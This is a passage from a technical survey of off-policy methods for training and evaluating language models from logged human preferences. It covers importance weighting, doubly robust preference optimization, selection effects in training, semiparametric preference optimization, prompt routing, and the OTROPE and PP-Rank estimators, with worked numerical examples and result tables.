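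That argument is incomplete because the logging policy has already made some pairs more common than others in the data set. An exact correction must also divide by that policy's probabilities of the two answers, as Ackermann and colleagues point out. They do this when reweighting reward models.

Zhou and colleagues' weights are proportional to the exact ones only if $\mu$ gives every answer the same probability. In the earlier example, the logging policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the target gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The exact weights for the pairs A–B, A–C and B–C are in the ratio 1 : 2.5 : 6.25, but Zhou and colleagues' formula gives 1 : 1.7 : 2.5. If the pairs came from the target, no correction would be necessary, but the formula would still give the same ratio because it doesn't depend on which policy produced them.

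Zhou and colleagues found another form of this last problem, in which answers the policy had just written received very uneven weights. Their practical version takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers don't get tiny weights. It also divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled at that point, which brings the weights of the policy's own answers closer to 1. The resulting weighting is best understood as a mild preference for answers that resemble what the policy would write.

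It helped in their tests, which used AlpacaEval 2 with a correction for answer length and GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent:

| Model and data | DPO | Weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7B), other models' answers | 20.6% | 24.4% |
| Mistral (7B), including its own answers | 37.9% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 (8B), other models' answers | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3 (8B), including its own answers | 44.2% | 45.8% |

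Changing the data raised DPO's win rate by 16 to 17 points, while weighting added 2 to 6. The two data sets may differ in more than who wrote the answers. On MT-Bench, the new data made little difference for Llama and lowered DPO's average score for Mistral from 7.36 to 7.14. Zhou and colleagues also found that having the losing answers come from the policy mattered more than having the winning ones come from it. This makes sense if training mainly needs to correct the model's own mistakes.

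### Is it worth collecting new data during training?

Collecting new answers, without new judgements, can fix one weakness of DPO and IPO. Both losses contain only ratios between the probabilities of logged answers, so they don't keep the policy's probabilities close to the reference policy's, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three answers, one of which never appears in the data. Any policy with the right ratio between the other two minimises the IPO loss, even if it gives the unseen answer 99 per cent of the time. Raheja and Pochhi describe hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which prevents this by measuring the KL penalty on answers from the current policy and needs no extra labels.

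The survey also presents a theorem that offline methods such as DPO need data covering every possible policy, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best one. Raheja and Pochhi attribute the difference to exploration. But if the reward model stays fixed, new answers add no information about what people prefer, and Huang and colleagues cite an analysis in which PPO needs the broader coverage too. In the 2025 results from Ackermann and colleagues described earlier, standard online training beat DPO in three of six settings and lost in the other three when both used the same fixed comparisons.

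The evidence for new judgements is stronger. In the 2026 experiments by Asghari and colleagues, described earlier, online training with well-chosen pairs needed less than a tenth of the comparisons to match offline training. Theory also supports collecting new judgements. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) extends IPO to maximising one preference, such as helpfulness, while keeping another, such as safety, above a minimum. The online version of this method has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the coverage of any logged data.

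New judgements also change IPO's objective. When the current policy writes both answers, it is compared with itself, and the 2025 paper describes an earlier proof that this amounts to seeking a Nash equilibrium through self-play. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the cyclic example, this policy gives A and C 43 per cent of the time each and B 14 per cent, whichever policy wrote the first data set. But Chen and colleagues' results show that repeated training may circle such an equilibrium without reaching it. Keeping some answers from a fixed source makes training more stable, but the policy is then still partly compared with that source.

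A developer who can't afford new judgements can still make better use of stored comparisons. PEPO improved on χPO using the same comparisons, and other researchers correct the estimated win rate with a doubly robust method. However, Barla and colleagues compared PEPO only with other offline methods, so their results don't show how many new judgements it could replace.

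## Can an off-policy estimate serve as the training objective?

A developer can train a policy by searching for the one with the highest estimated win rate. Xu and colleagues do this with the doubly robust estimator, and Bhargava and colleagues do it with each of their estimators for ranked lists. The search creates a difficulty that doesn't arise in evaluating one policy chosen in advance.

### The selection effect

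Suppose 100 policies are equally good, and the estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the 100 errors averages 2.5 standard deviations, so the policy with the highest estimate appears about 0.05 better than it is. With 10,000 policies, the overstatement would be about 0.08.

Picking the policy with the highest estimate does no harm if the policies are equally good, but it can favor a worse policy when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose one policy has a true win rate of 0.60 and a standard error of 0.01, while fifty others have a true win rate of 0.55 and a standard error of 0.05. The highest of the fifty estimates averages 0.66, so the search will usually pick one of the worse policies. Importance weighting tends to produce this uneven noise because its estimates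 are noisiest for the policies that differ most from the logging policy.

In practice, the errors aren't independent, because all the estimates use the same comparisons. If the errors of any two policies had a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement in the first example would be half as large. On the other hand, training a language model searches a continuous range of policies with billions of parameters, not a list of 100.

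Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest estimate $\hat W$ and $\pi^\circ$ the policy with the highest true win rate $W$. Since $\hat W(\hat\pi)\ge\hat W(\pi^\circ)$,

$$W(\pi^\circ)-W(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[W(\pi^\circ)-\hat W(\pi^\circ)\big]+\big[\hat W(\hat\pi)-W(\hat\pi)\big]$$

With an unbiased estimator, the first bracket has mean zero because $\pi^\circ$ doesn't depend on the data. The second bracket is the selection effect, and bounding it requires bounding the largest error over all policies that training could reach.

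One remedy is to rank policies by a cautious estimate, such as the original estimate minus two standard errors. In the example, this gives 0.58 for the good policy and about 0.56 for the other policy with the highest estimate, so the good policy usually ranks first. Ahmed, Wang and Wang's robust version of DPO applies the same principle by optimising for the worst-case reward within a range consistent with the data.

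### What penalties and clipping can do

With importance weights, the selection effect has no upper limit. Suppose each prompt has one logged comparison, and training makes the policy always give the logged winner. If the logging policy had a 1 in 17,000 chance of giving that answer, its weight is 17,000, and the prompt contributes 8,500 to the estimate of a win rate that can't exceed 1.

The doubly robust estimator has the same problem, even with a perfect preference model. Suppose people prefer the first answer 75 per cent of the time and the model predicts exactly that. For a fixed policy, the differences between outcomes and predictions cancel out over many comparisons. But a trained policy can favour whichever answer won on each prompt, so every difference raises its estimate. In the example, even a win by the expected answer would add $17{,}000\times0.25/2$, or about 2,100, to the estimate.

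A KL penalty does little to prevent this, because the estimate grows in proportion to the weight while the penalty grows only with the weight's logarithm. For the policy that always gives the logged winner, the penalty with $\beta=0.04$ is $0.04\times\log 17{,}000$, or about 0.39, while the apparent gain is in the thousands.

A larger $\beta$ also keeps the policy away from answers that really are better. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, always giving C yields the highest possible win rate against the logging policy, 0.70. A developer who knew every preference exactly and maximised the penalised win rate would get a win rate of 0.695 with $\beta=0.04$ but only 0.531 with $\beta=0.5$.

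Clipping limits the weights directly. With a ceiling of 2.5, the logged winner in the example would contribute at most 1.25 to the importance-weighted estimate. But clipping also introduces bias. If log weights have variance 4, as in an earlier calculation, about 71 per cent of the target policy's answers have weights above 2.5. Clipping these weights lowers the average weight from 1 to about 0.48, so the correction usually removes only part of the preference model's error.

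### Doubly robust preference optimization

Xu and colleagues call their method doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO). It solves

$$\max_\pi\;\hat W_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\hat\mu(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the estimated logging policy, which also serves as the reference policy. At each step, the current policy writes a few new answers $y$ to a logged prompt. The update then adds two terms:

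$$\hat g(y,y^{(2)})\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\;+\;\bar w(y^{(1)})\big[z-\hat g(y^{(1)},y^{(2)})\big]\nabla\log\pi(y^{(1)})$$

The first term raises the probability of a new answer more when the preference model $\hat g$ assigns it a higher chance of beating a logged one. This term needs no importance weight because the policy being trained generated the new answer. The second term uses the person's choice. If the logged answer $y^{(1)}$ won and the model had given it a 30 per cent chance, its probability rises in proportion to the difference, $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. If the model had given it a 95 per cent chance, the win has little effect. Each comparison counts in both orders, as in the estimator.

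DRPO clips the weight $\bar w$ to between 0.04 and 2.5. A logged answer with a true weight of 17,000 still affects the update, but only as much as one with a weight of 2.5. PPO's clipping, by contrast, can stop an answer from affecting the update at all. DRPO's limits are much tighter than the ceiling of 100 in the evaluation test on film reviews, which makes training more stable but more dependent on the preference model's accuracy.

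The KL penalty in the code also differs from the one in the objective. The researchers estimate it with GRPO's low-variance formula. Their printed loss holds the sampled answers fixed when this formula is differentiated, which gives, on average, the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the trained one. Suppose a policy puts half its probability on an answer that the reference gives once in a million times. The intended divergence is 6.2, but the opposite one is only 0.69. The implemented penalty therefore does less to keep the policy close to the data.

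### The error bounds and their assumptions

Xu and colleagues bound how far each method's policy falls short of the best one in expected reward when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Let $e_r$ be the size of the error in the reward model, $e_\mu$ the size of the relative error in the logging policy, $n$ the number of comparisons and $v$ a measure of the policy's flexibility. Leaving out constants and a smaller term in $v/n$, the bounds are:

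| Method | Bound on the shortfall | Last term if $e_r=0.1$ and $e_\mu=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| DRPO | $\beta+\sqrt{v/n}+e_\mu e_r$ | 0.02 |
| PPO | $\beta+\sqrt{v/n}+e_r$ | 0.1 |
| DPO | $e^{-c/\beta}+\frac1\beta\sqrt{v/n}+e_\mu$ | 0.2 |

Here $c$ is the smallest gap in reward between the best and second-best answers to any prompt. DRPO keeps the estimator's advantage that the two model errors are multiplied together. When people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, a similar bound holds for DRPO's win rate, with the preference model's error in place of $e_r$.

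The comparison with PPO changes once the largest importance weight is included. In the appendix, DRPO's last term is multiplied by that weight, and PPO's only by its square root. If the largest weight is 100, the last terms in the table become $100\times0.02=2$ for DRPO and $10\times0.1=1$ for PPO. DRPO's term is then smaller only if $e_\mu$ is below 0.1. The weight also multiplies DRPO's $\sqrt{v/n}$ term but not PPO's. These are upper limits, so they don't show which method would do better in a given case, nor do they establish a general advantage for DRPO.

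The assumptions are also demanding. Training must be able to reach the policy with the highest expected reward, and the weights must be bounded for every policy it could reach. The policy with the highest expected reward always gives the best answer, so the logging policy must have given that answer to every prompt with at least some minimum probability. This is plausible for a choice between seven approved replies but not for a long piece of free text. As in evaluation, both models must also be fitted on separate data. A preference model that has memorised the comparisons used in the correction predicts their outcomes almost perfectly, so the correction is close to zero even if the model judges new answers badly.

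DPO's bound also assumes that every possible answer has some minimum probability and that the best answer beats the second best by a fixed margin. The bound's last term depends on the policy having limited flexibility. A policy that could fit any rewards would learn the right reward gaps relative to a wrong reference, and a small $\beta$ would still lead it to the best answer.

### Results on summaries and dialogue

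The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for dialogue, trained on the HH data set of helpful and harmless conversations. GPT-4o-mini judged pairs of answers in random order. Its instructions for summaries included preferring the shorter one if it was clear and kept the main idea. Xu and colleagues tested DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model and with a more general one that doesn't assume hidden rewards.

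On summaries, both versions of DRPO clearly beat DPO and PPO at three sampling temperatures (settings for how random the answers are). The estimated logging policy was probably wrong, because it came from a model trained on human-written summaries, while other models had written the logged ones. The result is consistent with DRPO being robust to that error. On dialogue, DRPO with the general preference model did best. The Bradley–Terry version beat PPO in 57 per cent of comparisons but was about level with DPO.

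The comparison with PPO on dialogue is informative because both methods used the same reward model. Xu and colleagues found that PPO exploited overconfident reward models by repeating high-scoring tokens. DRPO's correction or its use of win rates might have prevented this. Raising an answer's reward from 5 to 10 doubles its score in PPO but increases its predicted chance of beating an answer with reward 0 by less than one percentage point. Running DRPO with only the first term of its update would help separate these explanations.

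*Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*, a set of slides by Xu, Ye and colleagues on the same work, compares DRPO with a wider range of methods. The table gives DRPO's win rate against each method on summaries. The last column gives each method's win rate against the starting model for dialogue on AlpacaEval 2, a broader set of instructions. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and the figures are corrected for answer length.

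| Method | DRPO's win rate against it, summaries | Its win rate against the starting model, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% | 92.2% |
| rDPO | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| DRPO | – | 86.4% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 85.1% |
| DPO | – | 83.9% |
| RSO | 69.5% | 80.6% |
| IPO | 98.5% | 78.3% |
| ORPO | 57.5% | 75.9% |
| CPO | 90.0% | 73.6% |

Dr. DPO, rDPO and cDPO are versions of DPO designed to tolerate mislabelled comparisons. DRPO beat all three on summaries. On AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction, DRPO was roughly level with rDPO and cDPO and almost 6 points behind Dr. DPO. Without the correction, DPO, cDPO, rDPO and DRPO were all within 1.7 points of one another.

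The developers didn't tune all the methods equally. For PPO, they searched over three penalty weights on summaries. On dialogue, they also tried three learning rates and chose the best of three reward models. They ran DPO and most of its variants with a software library's default settings, and Dr. DPO with the settings its creators suggested. DRPO also ran largely on defaults and, according to Xu and colleagues, wasn't extensively tuned. The comparison is therefore fair to PPO, but the margins over the DPO family are less reliable, since default settings may suit some methods better than others.

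The result for IPO suggests that this matters. IPO has the same goal as DRPO, a high win rate against the logging policy with a KL penalty, yet it lost 98.5 per cent of comparisons on summaries. Errors in the assumed logging policy could explain part of the gap, but a poorly suited setting seems at least as likely. Unlike DPO and IPO, DRPO also generates new answers during training and scores them with a preference model, so some of its lead may come from this rather than from double robustness.

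### Does training need accurate evaluation?

Bhargava and colleagues compared training on their estimators with ordinary RLHF and DPO, using the artificial problems described earlier with 1,000 logged records. In the first problem, the logging policy chose at random and people ranked two answers. In the second, the logging policy already favoured good answers. In the third, it again chose at random and people ranked four answers. All the methods used a small KL penalty.

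DPO was among the best methods in all three problems. SetDR, the doubly robust estimator for unordered sets, came second, and the direct method sometimes outperformed RLHF. The evidence is thin because the researchers show only one training run for each problem. The test also gave DPO two advantages that maximising an estimated value does not have. The true preferences followed the model DPO assumes, and the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities was a linear function of the policy's parameters, which reduces DPO to logistic regression, a problem with no poor local optima.

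DPO nevertheless did well without giving a usable estimate of a policy's value. Bhargava and colleagues left DPO and RLHF out of their test of absolute accuracy because both performed poorly on it. The rewards these methods fit are on a different scale from the probability that people agree with a policy's first choice. They also report that their own estimators ranked fixed policies better than those rewards did, but this better evaluation did not lead to better trained policies.

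Training requires knowing which changes to a policy would improve it. As with ranking, an error that is the same for every policy does no harm. But an estimator could be accurate to within 0.01 for nearly every policy and still fail in training if it greatly overrated a few, because the search for high estimates would lead to them. Most importantly, errors must not grow in the direction that training moves the policy.

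Developers still need accurate estimates to decide when to stop training, how large to make the penalty, and whether the new policy should replace the old one. They can get these estimates by holding back some comparisons from training. In the example of 100 equal policies, a developer could choose a policy with half the data and evaluate it with the other half. The smaller sample raises the standard error from 0.02 to 0.028, so the first half overestimates the winner by about 0.07. The estimate from the second half is unbiased because those comparisons played no part in the choice. If the developer uses the second half to choose between many training runs, the winning run's estimate from that half will again tend to be too high.

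### Learning without a fixed choice curve

Many of these methods assume a particular curve linking reward to choice. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, drops that assumption. People still have hidden rewards, but the probability of preferring $y$ to $y'$ can be any increasing function $\Phi$ of the difference:

$$P(y\succ y')=\Phi\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)$$

The DPO derivation showed that a reward difference equals $\beta$ times the margin $m_{\pi^*}(y,y')$, which measures how much more the best policy raises the log-probability of $y$ than that of $y'$. The choice probability is therefore an unknown increasing function of this margin, whatever the shape of $\Phi$. Econometricians call this a single-index model. Training can fit the policy whose margins best explain the choices and estimate that function at the same time.

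Suppose people prefer A to B 75 per cent of the time, and B to C 75 per cent of the time. Under the logistic curve that DPO assumes, they must then prefer A to C 90 per cent of the time. If the true figure is 80 per cent, DPO can't fit all three preferences exactly. A method that doesn't fix the curve in advance can, by using two equal steps in reward and a curve that flattens at larger gaps. Such a method needs prompts with at least three answers and a wide variety of reward gaps, because it can distinguish the rewards from the curve only by how the gaps add up.

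When the curve is unknown, the data don't determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and stretching the curve to match would leave the predicted choices unchanged. Kallus therefore replaces the penalty weight $\beta$ with a fixed limit on the KL divergence. After fitting the margins, the developer scales them up or down until the policy's KL divergence reaches that limit, so the original scale doesn't matter.

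There are three versions:

- **Profiled (PSPO)** finds the best-fitting increasing curve for each candidate policy and picks the policy with the highest likelihood. Kallus proves that it converges to the best policy but gives no rate.
- **Orthogonalized (OSPO)** looks at logged pairs with similar margins under the current policy and uses the share of wins among them as the predicted probability. Small errors in this estimated curve have only a second-order effect on the policy.
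- **Ranking (RSPO)** avoids estimating the curve. It compares one logged pair with another, and looks for margins that are higher when the first answer won than when it lost.

Like the doubly robust estimator, OSPO reduces the effect of errors in a supporting model, but its supporting model is just a curve in one variable, and it needs no importance weights. For a moderately complex class of policies, its error with $n$ comparisons falls as $n^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the bound for RSPO falls as $n^{-1/12}$. At these rates, halving the error would take 16 times as many comparisons for OSPO and 4,096 times as many for RSPO.

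Kallus tested the methods on artificial problems with 10 actions, 1,000 comparisons and a small neural network as the policy, averaging over 1,000 repetitions. The true curve was an equal mixture of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions, as would arise if half the raters leaned towards the first answer shown and half towards the second. At the largest shift, an answer won only 51 per cent of the time if its advantage was 0.5, and 94 per cent of the time if its advantage was 2.

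With no shift, the curve was logistic and all the methods did well. As the shift grew, DPO got worse, and so did RSPO, whose practical version uses a logistic loss to make training easier. PSPO's performance barely changed, but it was worse than that of OSPO, which was best throughout. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus also presents a proof-of-concept test with the language model Qwen3, in which a reward model supplied the true rewards.

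The theory assumes a finite set of answers, each of which the reference policy either never gives or gives with some minimum probability. It also requires the logged pairs to cover the answers the reference policy would give. The free curve relaxes only the assumed shape of the link between reward and choice. All raters and prompts share the same curve, so the model still cannot fit preferences that form a cycle.

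### Learning which model should answer

An off-policy estimate is a much more practical training objective when the policy has few actions to choose from. In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) study a router, a policy that picks which of several language models answers each prompt. People or an AI judge compare two models' answers at a time, and the developer can collect only a fixed number of comparisons.

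After a short phase of random comparisons, the method selects pairs in proportion to the estimated variance of the outcome, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the first model wins. For a given prompt, it picks a pair with $p=0.5$ about 2.8 times as often as a pair with $p=0.9$. For each prompt, the method then finds the models' Bradley–Terry scores that are closest to the estimated win probabilities. It adds a weighted correction based on the actual outcome of the comparison and chooses the router with the highest average corrected score.

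With only two models, the corrected score of the second relative to the first is

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}+\frac{z-\hat p}{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

where $\hat p$ is the second model's estimated chance of winning and $z$ is 1 if it won. Suppose the estimate is 0.75 but the true figure is 0.70. The uncorrected score is 1.10 and the true one 0.85. Averaged over many comparisons, the correction subtracts 0.27, which gives 0.83. With more models, the correction also divides by the chance that the algorithm selected the pair. The algorithm sets that chance itself, so nobody has to estimate a logging policy.

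The correction removes most of the error in the estimated probabilities, but it doesn't make people's choices follow Bradley–Terry. If preferences form a cycle, the method's target is still the closest Bradley–Terry scores. Unlike DPO's target, this one doesn't depend on which pairs the algorithm sampled, because the analyst decides how much each pair counts.

Roy and colleagues prove that the router's expected shortfall from the best available router falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of comparisons, and that no method can achieve a faster rate in general. The guarantee requires that the win probabilities stay away from 0 and 1 and that the errors in their estimates shrink faster than $T^{-1/4}$. In simulations and on three benchmark data sets for language models, the method found the best models with fewer comparisons than uniform sampling needed.

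The sampling rule can still waste comparisons. Suppose one model beats each of two others 90 per cent of the time, and those two are evenly matched. Under the rule, 58 per cent of comparisons are between the two weaker models, although the router should choose neither.

Importance weights cause much less trouble here than in text generation. Ten models form 45 pairs, so if all the pairs are equally uncertain, each comparison has a weight of 45. The method also keeps its estimated win probabilities away from 0 and 1, so no pair's chance of selection becomes tiny. A router can choose only among models that the algorithm has already compared, whereas a language model in training can move towards answers that nobody has judged.

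## Can logged preferences replace new comparisons for judging language models?

A developer might use old comparisons to rank models that people have already compared, or to score a new model. Scoring a new model is harder because the log contains no judgements of its answers. The main problem in ranking models is that some pairs of models, or some kinds of user, may appear in the log far more often than others.

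### Why the usual weights fail for a new model

Correct importance weights average 1, but nearly all the weights in a sample may be close to zero. Suppose the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities has a variance of 0.1 at each token and is independent across tokens. For 200-token answers, the log of an answer's weight then has a variance of 20. Half of the logged answers have weights below 0.00005, while half of the new model's answers have weights above 22,000. Only about 4 in a million logged answers have a weight that large, so a dataset of 1,400 comparisons would almost certainly contain none. The doubly robust correction is then close to zero, which leaves only the fitted model's prediction.

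An estimate can be stable across repeated runs and still be badly wrong. In a simulation in *OTROPE*, a paper from September 2026, the doubly robust estimator had 1,000 labelled records and faced the largest shift between the two policies. Its error was as large as the true value, 11.45, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 over 200 runs.

Companies that offer models only through an interface often don't reveal the probabilities. Calculating the weight requires the new model's probability of an answer that another model wrote, so an interface that reports probabilities only for the model's own output isn't enough.

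### OTROPE matches answers by meaning

*OTROPE* avoids probabilities by comparing what the answers mean. The developer has $n$ old answers with human labels and $m$ answers from the new model without any. One or more language models act as judges and predict, for every answer, the chance $\hat g$ that people would prefer it to an opponent's. The estimated win rate is

$$\hat V=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat g(\tilde y_j)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\big(z_i-\hat g(y_i)\big)$$

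where $\tilde y_j$ are the new model's answers, $y_i$ the old ones, and $z_i$ is 1 if the person preferred the old answer to its opponent's. The choice of $w_i$ distinguishes three methods. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) gives every label the same weight, $1/n$, which is right only if the judges make the same average error on both models' answers. The doubly robust estimator uses importance weights divided by $n$. OTROPE chooses non-negative weights that sum to 1 and make the old answers resemble the new ones as closely as possible.

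An embedding model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Optimal transport then finds the weights on the old answers that minimize the total distance needed to move them onto the new ones. Without further restrictions, each new answer's share of the weight, $1/m$, goes to the nearest old answer. The researchers use a smoothed version that spreads this share over several nearby old answers.

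Suppose the judges rate short answers correctly but underrate detailed ones by 0.20. Detailed answers make up 20 per cent of the old data and 80 per cent of the new model's output. PPI adds a correction of $0.2\times0.20=0.04$, but it should be $0.8\times0.20=0.16$. OTROPE gives the correction of 0.16 if the embedding separates short answers from detailed ones.

The method requires the judges' error to vary smoothly with the embedding. Two solutions to a calculation may differ by one digit and have almost the same embedding, although one is right and the other wrong. If the judges notice the difference, their error is small for both solutions and the similar embeddings do no harm. If they miss it, the nearest labelled answer may supply the wrong correction.

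The theoretical guarantee is weak for text. One term in the error bound falls as $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $n$ is the number of labels and $d_0$ is roughly the number of independent ways in which answers vary. If $d_0$ is 10, halving the term takes about 1,000 times as many labels. Another term falls as $m^{-1/d}$, where $m$ is the number of new answers and $d$ is the length of the embedding. The researchers shortened their embeddings to 128 numbers, so doubling the number of new answers reduces this term by only about half a per cent.

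### How accurate was OTROPE?

The researchers tested OTROPE on two public data sets, RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. They hid the human labels for the target's answers and later used them to calculate its true win rate. For RewardBench 2, the targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and a mixture of Claude and human writers. For Chatbot Arena, all the old answers came from Koala 13B, a much weaker model than either target. The table gives the mean absolute error over ten runs, with five small language models voting as judges. The last column shows the error when one much larger model judged the target's answers without correction.

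| Target | True win rate | Importance weighting | Doubly robust | PPI | OTROPE | DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.843 | 0.273 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.088 | 0.159 |
| Claude and human writers | 0.870 | 0.263 | 0.123 | 0.097 | 0.066 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4 | 0.755 | 0.414 | 0.130 | 0.124 | 0.029 | 0.153 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.607 | 0.272 | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.013 | 0.228 |

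OTROPE was the most accurate in every row. PPI++, a version of PPI that gives the judges less weight when they predict the old labels poorly, had errors of 0.118 to 0.365. If it gives the judges no weight, it returns the old model's win rate, which is a poor estimate for a much stronger model.

The comparison with the doubly robust estimator is less conclusive than it appears in the table. Since the real probabilities were unavailable, the researchers estimated the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish the two sets of answers. In a second test on Chatbot Arena, they replaced the embeddings with word counts and combined the judges with a learned rule instead of a vote. With the learned rule, switching to word counts cut the doubly robust estimator's error for GPT-4 from 0.088 to 0.023, compared with 0.013 for OTROPE. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, both methods had an error of 0.006.

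OTROPE's results for Claude were also unstable. Each of the ten runs drew 1,400 of the 1,408 available labels, so the runs used almost the same data. Even so, the standard deviation of OTROPE's error was 0.083, nearly as large as its average error, compared with 0.007 for PPI.

For Claude, averaging about 11 new human comparisons would give the same mean absolute error as using OTROPE with 1,400 old ones. Matching OTROPE's error would take about 140 new comparisons for GPT-4 and 900 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The old labels therefore saved a lot of work for GPT-3.5-Turbo and almost none for Claude, but a developer without the true win rates could not have known this in advance.

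### Best-of-N is an easier target

Logged preferences are much more useful for evaluating best-of-$N$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ answers. If the same model wrote the logged answers, the developer knows exactly how best-of-$N$ sampling differs from the logging policy, and can use the October 2026 method of Schweisthal and colleagues to calculate each answer's weight from its rank alone.

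The weight can never exceed $N$. If exact repeats are rare, the average squared weight is

$$\frac{N^2}{2N-1}\approx\frac N2$$

whatever the length of the answers. For an arbitrary new model, the average squared weight tends to grow exponentially with length. With $N=8$, the 3,973 logged answers in the researchers' test on mathematics problems have an effective sample size of about 930. With $N=256$, the formula gives 31, close to the 25 that they measured. Coverage is also automatic, because a best-of-N policy can return only answers that the model itself can write.

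A developer also has to choose $N$, since a larger value can lead to selecting answers whose scores are too high. Schweisthal and colleagues compare two rules for doing this. One picks the $N$ with the highest estimated accuracy. The other picks the $N$ with the highest lower confidence limit on the improvement over $N=1$, and keeps $N=1$ if no limit is above zero. The confidence limits account for the search over several values of $N$.

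For Qwen3.5-4B with a poor scoring function, $N=1$ was best. Choosing the $N$ with the highest doubly robust estimate reduced accuracy in 73 of 100 runs, with an average loss of 0.82 percentage points over all runs. The cautious rule reduced accuracy in 14 runs, with an average loss of 0.19 points. However, the cautious rule gains less when the scoring function is good. For Gemma 2 2B with a better scoring function, it gained 20.6 points, while choosing the highest estimate gained 22.9.

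The same formulas apply to human preferences, but more data would be needed if the preference labels are noisier than the correctness checks in these tests. The method can't evaluate a newly trained model, because the new model's answers aren't chosen from the old model's answers by a known rule.

### Ranking models from uneven comparisons

When every model is already in the log, the developer can weight pairs of models instead of whole answers. Public leaderboards rarely compare all pairs equally often. They may concentrate on models with similar scores, test new models quickly, or favour strong ones to keep users satisfied. Moondra and colleagues found this imbalance in Arena's data and gave the rarer pairs more weight when counting wins.

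Raw win rates can mislead because they depend on which opponents a model faced. A model that beats strong opponents 50 per cent of the time and weak ones 90 per cent of the time has a win rate of 70 per cent against an even mix. If 80 per cent of its comparisons are against strong opponents, its raw win rate is 58 per cent. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model reliably corrects for this only if people's preferences follow that model.

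Adaptive sampling causes another bias, even with a single opponent. Suppose a new model's true win rate is 0.5. The platform compares it once, then always compares it again after a win but only with probability 0.2 after a loss. Over many repetitions, its raw win rate averages 0.40, because a first win is always followed by a comparison that could lower the rate, while a first loss is usually not followed by one that could raise it. The average is 0.5 if the second outcome is divided by the probability that the second comparison takes place, counted as zero when it doesn't, and averaged with the first outcome.

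Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, combine this weighting with AI judges. Their method, PP-Rank, can estimate win rates, Bradley–Terry scores or average ratings. For the win rate of one model over another, its estimate is approximately

$$\hat p=\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}f(\tilde x_j)+\frac1T\sum_{t}\frac{z_t-\lambda f(x_t)}{q_t}$$

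The first sum averages the judge's predictions $f$ over $M$ prompts without human labels. The second covers those of the $T$ rounds in which the platform chose this pair. It takes the difference between each human choice $z_t$ and the judge's prediction, and divides it by $q_t$, the probability that the platform chose the pair. If the judge predicts a win rate of 0.70 and the true rate among people is 0.60, the second sum removes the extra 0.10 on average when $\lambda=1$.

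The number $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. With $\lambda=0$, the method uses only human choices. PP-Rank estimates the best $\lambda$ from the data, and Sargent and colleagues prove that in large samples using the judge never increases the total variance of the scores. The guarantee requires that the probability of choosing each pair is known and stays above some minimum, and that, given the prompt and past data, the choice of pair doesn't depend on how the current user would judge the answers.

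### What AI judges add to a ranking

Sargent and colleagues tested PP-Rank on stored answers from 10 models. Each of 1,000 simulations used 10,000 comparisons and 30,000 extra prompts with only AI judgements. In 90 per cent of rounds, the platform chose a pair from the five models with the highest current scores, and in the rest it chose any pair at random. The least-sampled pairs might therefore have only about 22 comparisons each.

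PP-Rank reduced the mean squared error of the scores to 0.0072, from 0.0112 with weighted human choices alone. One would expect about the same gain from 55 per cent more human comparisons. PP-Rank also recovered the exact order of all 10 models in 36 per cent of simulations, up from 29 per cent.

The researchers also checked 90 per cent confidence intervals for the difference in score between each pair of models. The table gives the share of simulations in which the interval contained the true difference, for the pair with the lowest share.

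| How the platform chose pairs | Human choices, unweighted | Human choices, weighted | AI judges only | PPI++ | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly among the top five | 40% | 88% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| Favouring similar scores | 50% | 87% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% | 0% | 86% | 87% |
| A variant of Arena's 2025 rule | 72% | 88% | 0% | 17% | 88% |

Weighting mattered little under Arena's 2024 rule, which spread comparisons almost evenly, but it mattered a lot under the other rules. Using the AI judges alone gave invalid intervals under every rule because nothing corrected the judges' bias.

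Adaptive sampling can still be worthwhile if the platform accounts for it. A separate test measured how often the best model could be identified with confidence. With weighted human choices, this happened in 38 per cent of simulations when the platform chose pairs evenly and 52 per cent when it concentrated on models that might still be best. Adding the judges raised the figure to 74 per cent.

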